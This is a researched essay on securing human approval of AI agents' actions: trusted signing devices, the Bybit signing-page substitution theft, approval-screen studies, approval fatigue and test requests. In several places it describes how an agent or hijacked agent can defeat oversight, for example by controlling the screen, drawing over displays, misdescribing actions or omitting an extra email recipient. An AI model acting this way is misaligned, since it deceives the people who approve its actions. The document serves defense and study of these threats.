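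A compromised computer can therefore show P the supplier's real account while the key signs a request naming the thief's account. The payment service receives a valid signature over the correct action hash from a genuine device that a person has just touched.

Sellers and reporters say a touch proves more than this. IBM's Kaul, writing with the security-key maker Yubico, calls a touch "clear proof that a specific, verified human authorized the action". When Yubico released its YubiKey 5.8 firmware in July 2026, Tech Times wrote that a touch proves a human "consciously authorized that specific action".

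The new firmware includes an early version of a function for signing arbitrary data. According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, the key signs exactly the bytes it receives, and the computer typically hashes the message first. Yubico's *Code and connections* describes a developer event the company held, where several teams used this function to approve agents' actions and showed that changing one byte after approval invalidates the signature. The relevant risk here is a change made before the person touches the key, because the computer determines which hash is sent to the key.

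In the system Kaul describes, the approver receives a separate request with details such as the amount and the vendor. If that request appears on a machine the agent can't access, the approver can read the true details before touching the security key. The protection then comes from that machine's screen, and the key's signature is not evidence that the approver used that machine.

Passkeys raise the same problem. A passkey is a private key for logging in to a particular service, stored on its owner's phone, computer or security key. The service sends a challenge, and the device signs it. As Kodathala and colleagues point out, the device doesn't display the challenge, so the person sees only what the web page or app shows. They add that a passkey on the agent's own machine isn't independent of the agent.

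This affects any mandate a person signs with an ordinary passkey. In Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, the challenge is the hash of the mandate, and a program displays the mandate's text on the local machine or a phone. An agent that controlled the local machine could show P the agreed weekly cap of €60,000 while the hash covered a mandate for €6 million. Ganesan excludes attackers with administrator rights on the machine, whereas Breckenridge and colleagues assume the agent has full control of it. Ganesan's design also grades how well hardware protects the agent's key, but those grades don't cover the screen on which P read the mandate.

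AP2's rule about the trusted screen keeps a language model out of the program that displays the mandate, but doesn't stop an agent on the same computer from drawing over the display or clicking the button. AP2 also lets a merchant or payment company accept signatures from agent providers on an approved list instead of signatures made with the user's own credential. The merchant or payment company then relies on the provider's word that the user agreed.

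Verifiable Intent, a companion framework from Mastercard and Google, links each user to a key that is "often anchored in device-based authentication", according to Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance. The strength of the resulting evidence depends on the device. The same is true of Role Delegation Tokens, mandates that a person signs with a YubiKey, although Yubico presents them as proof that a physically present human approved a specific action.

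Designers can keep the passkey format but use a device that displays what the person is approving. The Wultra Talisman uses the same standard as other security keys, but the service puts the action itself into the challenge, and the Talisman displays it before asking for a PIN. Ganesan's challenge contains only a hash, and no device could recover the text from it. Ganesan's protocol would also have to send the mandate to the device, so that the device could display it and compute the hash itself.

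### Phones, wallets and what they cost

Countersign shows that a phone people already own can meet the condition. At enrolment, the Android version creates a key in secure hardware, and every signature with that key requires a fingerprint or face check. Google's attestation confirms both facts and identifies the app that created the key. At each approval, the service obtains a fresh statement from Google that the app is genuine and the operating system unmodified. The app blocks other programs from drawing over the request and checks that its window is in front when P approves.

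The phone's secure hardware can confirm that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen, so linking the two depends on the app and the operating system. Android once had a feature that avoided this dependence by having the secure hardware display and sign the request, but it was withdrawn because few apps used it and it cost too much to maintain.

Phone users also have to trust Google or Apple to attest honestly, and enrolment stops if the company's servers are unreachable. An attestation describes the phone at one moment, so later attacks on the operating system can go undetected. On Android, an attack after the phone starts can go undetected until the next restart. On an iPhone, an attack can go undetected from enrolment onwards, because Apple issues its attestation only once and doesn't report whether someone has removed the system's restrictions. The iPhone's hardware also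 can't prove to the service that the key requires a face or fingerprint check.

A Ledger wallet doesn't depend on a phone's operating system. Its secure chip controls the screen and inputs, and P approves by pressing two buttons or holding a finger on the wallet's screen. The company has to buy a wallet for each approver. It would also have to install Countersign or write its own app, because no app that Ledger offered in 2026 used the attested key in the necessary way.

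Whichever device the manufacturer chooses, the service has to change. Countersign's service takes about 1,000 lines of code, and each app about 150, not counting routine supporting code. The manufacturer can make this change to its own payment service, but not to its bank's service or a supplier's website. To protect files on P's computer in the same way, it would need a local service that the agent can't reach, because the theorem also applies when the agent and the gate share a machine.

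The last drawback is that the key has no backup. Countersign offers no recovery phrase because P could use one to copy the key to the agent, so an officer who loses a phone has to enrol a new one. The company should handle that enrolment as carefully as the first, preferably in person.

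## Showing signers what their signature will do

A trusted device protects finance officer P from a dishonest computer only if P can tell from its screen what the signature will do. Security engineers call this requirement "what you see is what you sign". It has three parts:

1. The display matches the data that the signature covers.
2. The signer can read that data.
3. The signer can work out the action's effect from it.

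If the screen shows the supplier's usual account while the device signs a different one, the display is inaccurate. If the screen shows only the action hash, 64 hexadecimal digits, the display is accurate but P can't read it. A screen with "Set field 7 of record 118 to DE00 1000 2000 3000 4000 11" is accurate and legible, but P must also know that field 7 holds the account that will receive Friday's €18,200.

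European law requires part of this for remote electronic payments. As Kodathala and colleagues summarise the rules, the payer must see the amount and the payee while approving, and changing either must invalidate the approval code. Changing bank details in the manufacturer's supplier register isn't a payment, so the manufacturer has to set its own standard for it.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve in a Safe account that needed at least three signatures. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from it, including 401,347 ether, the currency of Ethereum. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026). The security consultants Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct it from the attackers' code and the public ledger:

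1. The attackers took over a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page through which Safe's customers sign. The page kept working normally except when Bybit's signers used it for this account.
2. A Bybit signer opened the page to approve what looked like a routine internal transfer.
3. The page kept a copy of that transfer and sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet for signing.
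4. Once the signer had approved, the page attached the new signature to the copy, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
5. With three signatures in hand, the attackers submitted the substituted transaction themselves. The contract found the signatures valid and executed it.

The substituted transaction exploited the way a Safe account stores its code. The account holds the money and a pointer to a second contract, which contains the rules for spending the money. When the account makes an ordinary call to another contract, that contract's code runs on its own records. In a "delegatecall", the account runs the other contract's code as its own, which lets that code rewrite the account's records. The attackers had written a contract whose function had the same name and inputs as a standard token transfer. When Bybit's account ran it by delegatecall, the function moved no tokens and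 overwrote the pointer. The attackers' code then controlled the account, and they emptied it.

All three parts of the requirement failed. The web page showed one transaction while the signers' wallets signed another. The wallets received the true data, but mostly as long hexadecimal strings. Rivas and colleagues mocked up both requests on common wallets and found them easy to confuse. The most important difference from Bybit's usual ether transfers was the operation type, which was 1 instead of 0. Even a signer who noticed the 1 might have approved, because Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall to move tokens on 14 January. Decoding the long string would have produced the word "transfer" and an amount of zero.

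Nobody forged a signature, and the contract executed what the three people had signed. More signers would not have helped if they had relied on the same page, just as extra checkers add little when they all read the same forged invoice.

### What would have exposed the substitution

A second check of the transaction could have caught the substitution. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends running a verification script on a separate, secure computer and comparing its hash with the one on the hardware wallet, byte by byte. If a signer had entered the intended transfer into the script, the two hashes would have differed. The signer would then have known not to sign, though not what the other transaction did.

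The signer has to compare the whole hash, because an attacker who can vary some unimportant field needs only about four billion tries to match eight chosen hex digits, which a computer can manage easily. The script also has to get the transaction details from a source the attacker can't tamper with. If it had loaded the substituted transaction, the hashes would have matched, and the signer would still have had to interpret a delegatecall.

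Safe could also have checked that the signature matched the transfer. Its queue apparently accepted a pair that didn't match, and Rivas and colleagues found that Safe has since added code to refuse such pairs. That prevents this version of the attack, but someone who controls the page could still submit the substituted transaction openly and falsify what the page displays.

Bybit mainly needed to send ether and tokens. A contract limited to those jobs would have prevented the attack, because it would have had no delegatecall. Its requests would also have fitted on a small screen as a recipient, a currency and an amount.

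The last safeguard is a rule-based check, which works even if nobody understands the attackers' contract. A rule such as "only transfers to our own wallets" would have been enough to reject the request. But a Safe contract accepts a valid set of signatures from anyone who submits them, so an internal checking service could have stopped the theft only if the contract had also required the service's approval. The service could have held a key that every transaction needed, or the company could have put the rule in a guard on the account.

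It's unclear how many of these precautions Bybit lacked. Trail of Bits infers from outside that the signers probably used general-purpose computers and had no second way to verify a transaction, but warns that some of its inferences may be wrong.

On 29 October 2026, thieves took a record $6.3 billion from another exchange, Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update* reports no evidence that a private key leaked and attributes the theft to unauthorised withdrawal requests. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) describes one wallet that held more than $2.5 billion in 64 assets and paid customers automatically. The attacker got Binance's systems to sign a note that put the wallet under the control of the attacker's program, instead of requesting 64 payments. Binance was still investigating at the end of October, but on this account a better screen would not have helped,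 because nobody was looking at one. A separately administered rule blocking any request to change the wallet's controls might have prevented that part of the loss.

### Structured signing and nested calls

Wallets used to ask people to sign strings of bytes that only the requesting website could interpret. EIP-712, an Ethereum standard, replaces the string with named fields, such as a recipient and an amount. The wallet displays these fields and signs a hash computed from them, so the display and the signature come from the same data. That is enough to make a simple payment request readable.

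A Safe transaction isn't that simple, because one of its fields can contain a complete second instruction. A wallet that supported EIP-712 would have displayed Bybit's substituted transaction roughly like this:

| Field | Value on the screen | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| To | A 40-digit hexadecimal address | The attackers' contract |
| Value | 0 | The request itself moves no ether |
| Data | A long hexadecimal string | Run the function named "transfer" |
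| Operation | 1 | Run it with power over this account's own records |

Every value is correct, but the third column is missing. Rivas and colleagues explain that EIP-712 gives the wallet no way to detect that the data field holds another call, or to decode it.

A wallet that tries to decode the call from the contract's published list of functions and inputs relies on the contract's author, who writes that list. Bankless' *Ethereum Foundation Introduces Clear Signing to End Blind Transaction Approvals* warns that a malicious contract can use the list to deceive the wallet. A function's name doesn't prove what the function does, as the "transfer" function in the Bybit theft shows.

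A newer system, Clear Signing, gets the explanation from other people. Wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched it on 12 May 2026, as Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, announced. It works in four steps:

1. Someone who knows a contract writes a description of what its functions do and how a wallet should display them, in a format called ERC-7730.
2. A public registry stores the description.
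3. Independent reviewers attest that it is accurate, using a second standard, ERC-8176.
4. Each wallet decides which reviewers to trust and displays the transaction in the words of the description.

Ledger, the wallet maker that first proposed the format, says that Clear Signing adds a display layer and doesn't change the transaction. Existing contracts can therefore use it unchanged. But the signature covers only the transaction, not the explanation, so an auditor can't tell from the signature which words the signer saw. The manufacturer controls its own request format, so it can avoid this by including a hash of the displayed text in the data that P signs. That would prove which text P's device was supposed to display, though not that P read it.

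Bruikman encourages wallet developers to support the standard and application developers to write accurate descriptions, but adoption is voluntary. Contracts without a trusted description will therefore remain common for some time, and the attackers' contract would presumably have lacked one. If a wallet shows only hexadecimal strings and an ordinary approval button for such contracts, its owner is no better off than Bybit's signers were.

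### Keeping the approved action unchanged

*Approval Laundering* (2026) credits a stricter rule to Weng, who calls it consent integrity. The screen must show every security-relevant fact that an analysis program can reliably extract. If the program can't classify an action, the screen must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The protection depends on how well the program analyses requests. But even a program with no information about the attackers' contract could have labelled the Bybit request "effect unknown", and a company can refuse to sign any request with that label.

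Even when the display is accurate, the action can change before the service executes it, and the service then does something the signer did not approve. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test for this in eight of the software frameworks that run agents, and in four of them the action could change after a person had approved it. They also cite a report of approval dialogs that showed one file path while the action followed a link to a different file.

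The manufacturer would have the same problem if P approved a payment "to the account on file" and someone edited the file an hour later. The action hash would still match, so the request has to contain the account number itself.

### Who writes the description

If an agent misreads an invoice, its description of the payment will repeat the error, and a hijacked agent can describe the payment however the attacker likes. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models from nine vendors as automated approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when given the agent's own account of each request, and 98% when trusted code built the description from the actual request.

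In one test, the agent copied an email to an extra recipient and didn't mention this in its description. All 15 models approved the request when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown an accurate one. With accurate descriptions, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though the researchers attribute most of those refusals to placeholder text in their test material. No people took part, so the figures are better evidence about the manufacturer's AI checkers than about P and Q.

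### Testing four approval screens on people

Hossain and colleagues tested 80 volunteers recruited through social media and showed each volunteer one of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious, for 960 decisions in all. The requests concerned email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

The plainest screen showed a short description of the next action. The second added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth showed the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and summarized their combined effect in one statement above the buttons. That statement didn't call the effect a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the instructions.

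| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Plus exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Plus instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

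Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third, and by another 8.3 when the fourth reorganised those facts. After statistical adjustment, the second drop was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the reorganisation may have made no difference to safety. But people decided about five seconds faster with the fourth screen than with the third, so a company that already collects the facts has little reason not to state the consequence.

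However, the fuller screens are tiring. On a standard questionnaire that scores workload out of 100, volunteers rated the third and fourth screens at 44 and 43, compared with 27 for the plainest. The fourth also took 17 seconds longer than the plainest. That is easy to justify if the manufacturer changes bank details ten times a week, because it adds less than three minutes for each officer, but not for hundreds of small payments.

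Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Real finance staff know their suppliers, but they may pay less attention because they rarely see a malicious request.

### How a harmless step completes a forbidden sequence

The study included requests that looked harmless by themselves, such as the email to the auditor described earlier. To see that the email broke the rule, a signer would have to connect its attachment to the raw invoice rows behind it and to the user's instruction to send only totals. A screen that shows only the final email leaves out the rows and the instruction.

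A similar problem could defeat the manufacturer's phone check. Suppose the company lets the agent update suppliers' phone numbers on its own, since that moves no money and is easy to undo. On Monday the agent takes a new number for supplier 118 from an email. On Thursday it requests a new bank account for the same supplier. P calls the number that was on file before the request arrived, and the thief answers. Each step followed the rules, and the call seems to give P independent evidence.

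To catch this, the service has to record where information came from. Let $L(z)$ be the set of sources behind an item $z$. When the agent creates a new item $z'$ from the items $z_1, \dots, z_k$, Hossain and colleagues' monitor keeps all of their sources:

$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup \dots \cup L(z_k).$$

The monitor may keep inputs that had no influence on the agent, because it doesn't determine which ones the agent used. For supplier 118, both the phone number and the account number would trace back to the same new email address, so P could see that the call proved nothing.

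When the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown". In a separate test with prepared cases, it detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected 48 without the links between items, and only 16 with no memory of the sequence. If a screen relies on such a monitor, the reviewer won't see the violations it misses and may trust a summary that is wrong but shows no uncertainty.

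Stating the consequence in one sentence doesn't always help either. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the composed statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest such cases may need a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

An agent may have already done something irreversible by the time it asks for approval. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries a second restaurant. The approval request for the second booking should mention that the first restaurant already has the address.

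### Two screens for a change of bank details

The manufacturer can turn this evidence into display rules:

- The payment service writes the screen from the actual request and its own records. The agent's summary never appears as fact. If the company includes it at all, it goes in a box marked as unverified.
- The screen shows full values. Two accounts that end in the same four digits must not look alike.
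- The heading states the effect, including what will happen later because of the change.
- The company's own rule appears word for word next to the facts that P needs to apply it.
- Related recent changes appear with their sources, and P can open the records behind every claim.
- Missing evidence appears as missing.

Here is a bad screen for Thursday's request:

> **Supplier update ready**
>
> I've checked the new bank details for Brandt Packaging and everything matches. Approving today will avoid a late payment.
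>
> Account ending 8000
>
> **Approve** | **Remind me later**

The agent wrote the text, so the claim to have checked is not evidence that a check took place. The screen omits the old account and the fact that the change affects more than one payment. It also includes wording that urges P to hurry, and it has no option to refuse.

A good screen for the same request would contain the following:

| Part of the screen | Content |
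|---|---|
| Heading | Send all future payments for supplier 118, Brandt Packaging, to a new account |
| Current account | DE00 1000 2000 3000 4000 11, in use since March 2019 |
| New account | LT00 5000 6000 7000 8000, never used before |
| Next payment affected | €18,200 on Friday 11 December |
| Company rule | "Confirm by phone, on a number we have held for at least 90 days." |
| Phone number on file | Replaced by the purchasing agent on Monday 7 December. The previous number dates from 2019 |
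| Source of both changes | Emails from one address, which first wrote to the company on 4 December |
| Not established | Who owns the new account |
| Choices | Refuse, or record a call to the 2019 number and then approve |

The rule requires a number that is at least 90 days old. The current one is three days old, and P can open the older one with one click, so P doesn't need to spot a clever forgery.

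A hardware wallet's screen is too small for all of this. It should show at least the supplier, the full new account number and the fact that all future payments will go there. P can read the rest on a computer. To avoid repeating Bybit's mistake, Q should review the request through separately maintained software on another machine.

An attacker who takes over the payment service could still show false history on both screens. So when P calls the 2019 number, the supplier should read out its new account number, and P should check every digit against the account number shown on the device that is about to sign.

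## Keeping approval from becoming automatic

The screen for Brandt Packaging shows finance officer P an instruction to phone the supplier on its 2019 number. This stops the thief only if P reads the instruction and makes the call. If the last 300 requests were all genuine, P may approve this one out of habit. The payment service will then receive a valid signature from a trusted device over the correct action hash.

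### How people treat agents' requests

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask for permission often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or that had flaws which could let this happen. Of these, 158 described confirmed incidents. In 105 of the 290 reports, the way users reviewed requests contributed to the problem. Users had switched approvals off in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do; some reports involved both. Zhong and colleagues think unclear prompts lead users to switch approvals off, because people who face hundreds of prompts they can't interpret stop answering them. Public reports are not a random sample, so these numbers don't show how common each problem is.

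*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

People who use Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

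Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI checker that Anthropic sells as part of the product blocked 89% of the same commands.

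The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have cared less than P would. The decline during sessions may occur because people tire, or because those who click fastest are the ones who reach 50 prompts.

### Why attention fades

People stop noticing a warning that appears often and never matters. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2010 that found people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. People are likely to give just as little thought to an approval screen if it has the same layout every day and the right answer is always "approve".

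Harmful cases are also easier to miss when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some of this is a reasonable response to experience. Suppose 80% of fraudulent requests come from an unfamiliar email domain, but so do 2% of genuine ones. If half of all requests are fraudulent, the chance that a request from an unfamiliar domain is fraudulent is

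$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.8}{0.5 \cdot 0.8 + 0.5 \cdot 0.02} = 98\%.$$

If only one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, the chance is

$$\frac{0.001 \cdot 0.8}{0.001 \cdot 0.8 + 0.999 \cdot 0.02} = 3.8\%.$$

P would have to investigate about 26 such requests to find one fraud. P would learn from the other 25 to ignore unfamiliar domains, even though an unfamiliar domain is as good a clue as before. For the same reason, the study on approval screens, like any study in which half the requests are malicious, probably overstates how many malicious requests a signer would catch at work.

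A larger company might send one signer 200 requests a day. At 33 seconds each, the median time with the best of those screens, reviewing them takes 110 minutes of concentrated reading a day. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the signer sees one per five-day week, after about nine hours of reading. A signer who approves everything without reading saves those nine hours and is still right 99.9% of the time.

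A good checker makes the signer's job harder in one respect, because the harmful requests that still reach the signer are rare and were convincing enough to get past the checker. If the checker stops 89% of harmful requests, the signer sees one only about every nine weeks.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, which is close to a two-person quorum. Some studies favour the practice. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, although its researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), a summary from the US government health agency AHRQ, describes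 a simulation in which pairs of nurses identified more errors than single nurses.

The benefit was less clear in a real children's hospital, where observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*). The rules required a double check for 3,563 doses, and nurses completed one for 93.5% of them. But only 36 of the checks, or 1% of those required, were independent. In the others, one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Among the doses that required a double check, checking had no significant link to fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21).

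Where the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses may check more carefully when they decide for themselves that a dose needs it. The doses they chose to check may also have differed in other ways, which an observational study can't rule out.

Two people can go through the whole procedure and still miss an error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check but did not. In 14 of these cases, they discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital exercise with planted errors, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double check.

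Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, warn that studies often count a double check as done if the paperwork records it, regardless of the check's quality. The manufacturer's log of signatures has the same limitation.

### Why a second signer can make the first less careful

Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, tested what happens when the two checks really are independent. Their trial put 82 nurses through two-hour simulations with planted errors. Nurses who checked alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs caught 77.7%. If both members of a pair had been as good as a nurse working alone, and their misses had been independent, the pairs would have caught

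$$1 - (1 - 0.663)^2 = 88.6\%.$$

The pairs did about as well as two independent checkers who each catch 53% of errors. Some errors may have been hard for everyone, which would explain part of the gap. The researchers also found social loafing, the tendency of people to put in less effort when they share a task. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first and a colleague checked after them. For these nurses, adding a second check brought no significant benefit, but experienced nurses caught 82.5% of errors in pairs and 63.2% alone.

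A signer can have sensible reasons to read less carefully when someone else must also sign. Suppose P's careful reading prevents an expected loss of €25 per request when P signs alone. If P believes a co-signer, Q, will catch 80% of whatever P misses, the same effort prevents an expected loss of only €5. If Q reasons the same way about P, neither reads carefully.

Two careless signers can be worse than one careful one. If one signer working alone catches a share $r$ of harmful requests, and each of two independent signers catches only $s$, the pair does worse when

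$$s < 1 - \sqrt{1 - r}.$$

With $r = 66.3\%$, that happens when $s$ falls below 42%. The nurses stayed above this level, but they were taking part in an experiment.

A difference in seniority can make automatic approval more likely. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. Similarly, if P manages Q, Q's signature may mean little more than that P has already signed.

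People also rely on automated checkers. In *Automation*, Skitka gave 80 students a simplified flying task, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

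These students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Overall, they gave about 89 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 84 without it. They did better on ordinary events but much worse on the few where the aid failed, which are the cases a co-signer is there to catch.

*Automation bias and errors* (2000) reports that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation didn't announce. Training reduced how many of the automation's wrong instructions people followed, but not how many events they missed.

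The manufacturer should therefore avoid putting a green "Checker approved" label above P's buttons. The screen can still show facts the checker has established, such as the age of the phone number, and show the checker's verdict after P has answered.

### Fewer and better requests

The most obvious remedy is to ask less often. Sorting actions by risk removes many requests, and combining the rest can remove more. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews their net effect at the end. It interrupts the user earlier only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less.

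Anthropic's data also suggest that people engage more with larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. (Plans may also just need more correction.)

The manufacturer could hold its large payments until the afternoon and show P one list, grouped by supplier, with anything unusual at the top. P's signature would have to cover a hash of every payment on the list. However, P may not read to the end of a long list.

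Reducing the number of requests doesn't guarantee more careful answers. In Yan's short experiment, people who reviewed only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them blocked no more overreach than people who reviewed all 18. The two groups felt about equally in control.

Salerno and colleagues also warn about learning rules from past approvals, because repeated approval may reflect tiredness or time pressure instead of a considered preference. Under the earlier suggestion, the agent could pay a €900 monthly invoice on its own once finance has approved it twelve times. If P gave those approvals by habit, they are weak evidence for the rule. Someone should compare the invoice with the contract before the company adopts the rule.

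### Reasons, hidden approvals, rotation and pauses

Many approval systems make signers type a reason, but signers can easily type "checked, OK", and making people answerable for their decisions doesn't reliably change what they do. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this correlation doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the difference.

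The same pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that weren't there. P could likewise write an honest account of a check that never happened. It is better to ask for something P can get only by doing the check. For a change of bank details, P could type the new account number as the supplier reads it out over the phone, and the service could compare it with the request without showing P the number first. P would then also compare the two on the signing device.

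Specific instructions help for a similar reason. In one simulation, the share of identity errors that nurses caught was 65 percentage points higher when their checklist included an explicit instruction to check the patient's identity.

Another remedy is to hide each signer's decision from the other until both have answered. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Independent checks brought a measurable benefit in the trial, while checks in which nurses influenced each other on the ward did not. But the trial didn't compare independent pairs with pairs who talked. P would also still know that Q will sign too, so hiding their answers can't remove social loafing.

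Independent checking also takes time. It added about five minutes per set of medicines in the trial, and Westbrook (2026) reports in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that nurses overwhelmingly considered it unworkable on a busy ward. At that rate, checking ten changes of bank details a week would take the manufacturer an extra 50 minutes, which is manageable.

Rotating signers would break up pairs who have learned to trust each other's signatures. It might also bring in people who take less for granted. In the nursing trial, less experienced nurses working alone caught 73.0% of errors, compared with 63.2% for experienced ones. But a newcomer to finance won't know that a supplier never orders through a particular office. Rotation also means that each person sees harmful requests less often. If four people share the 200 daily requests, each sees a harmful one about once a month.

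The evidence for pauses is the weakest. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that a signer should stop well before the fiftieth request, but the experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention. Still, a limit of 25 requests per sitting does little harm if none of them is urgent.

### Planting test requests

A company can find out how attentive its signers are by sending them harmful requests on purpose. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. For the manufacturer, a test could work like this:

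1. Someone outside finance writes a realistic fraudulent request, such as a change of bank details backed by a forged email. That person files its action hash in a sealed register.
2. The payment service marks the request number as used, so that no set of signatures can execute the change.
3. The service sends the request to P at a random time, through the normal queue.
4. If P approves it, the service records a miss and tells P. If P refuses, it records a catch.

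The second step is essential because P's signature on a test is a real signature on a harmful action. In a test on a Safe account, a company should never collect enough real signatures to execute the transaction, because anyone could then submit it and the contract would execute it. Without the register, an insider caught attempting a real fraud could claim it was only a test.

Tests also make signers see harmful requests more often. If one request in 100 is a test, the signer at the larger company sees about two bad requests a day instead of one a week. The experiments with rare targets suggest that this should help people notice real bad requests, though it may also make them refuse more legitimate ones. It won't help if every test has the same obvious flaw, so the tests should copy the attacks the company fears most, including those its checkers miss.

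### What the results can show

Suppose P receives 30 tests and refuses them all. If P's true miss rate is $m$, the chance of this happening is $(1-m)^{30}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} = 9.5\%.$$

So even if P gets a perfect score, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is nearly one harmful request in ten. For a perfect score, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

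| Tests | Misses | Highest miss rate compatible with the result (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 30 | 2 | 19.5% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

With two tests a day, the larger company would have 30 results for a signer in three weeks. If the manufacturer sent P one test a week, it would need seven months to get 30 results, and P's habits could change in that time. It can pool the results for P and Q, but then it learns only their average. The bound also applies only to attacks that resemble the tests.

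The approval rate is much easier to collect, but it says almost nothing about vigilance. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $f$ the share of good requests that the signer wrongly refuses, and $m$ the miss rate as before. The approval rate is

$$(1-h)(1-f) + hm.$$

When one in 1,000 requests is harmful, replacing a perfect signer with one who misses every harmful request changes the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. For example, a signer who catches every harmful request and wrongly refuses 3% of good ones approves 96.9% of requests. Someone who refuses 3% of requests at random, without reading any of them, approves 97.0%.

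Anthropic's 97% could therefore come from either kind of user, and the experiment with dangerous commands is much stronger evidence of inattention. The rise from 93% doesn't show that users became less careful either, because the agent may have started making better requests.

Response times help a little more. AWS advises companies to log when each request arrived and when the reviewer answered, and to look for signs of fatigue. If P approves a change of bank details two seconds after opening it, P can't have phoned the supplier. A five-minute delay doesn't show that P made the call, though, because P may have been doing something else.

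The company should also track how many genuine requests each signer refuses. Otherwise, someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the tests.

### Whether routine approval is worth having

Some people conclude that agents shouldn't need routine human approval. Anthropic has made its automated checker the default for most Claude Code plans. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two methods, and Anthropic benefits when its agents can work longer without interruption. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to defend clicking through prompts as a safeguard.

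Anthropic's figures also show how little an inattentive person adds to a good checker. The checker let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of the checker's. Requiring both approvals would have cut the share that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

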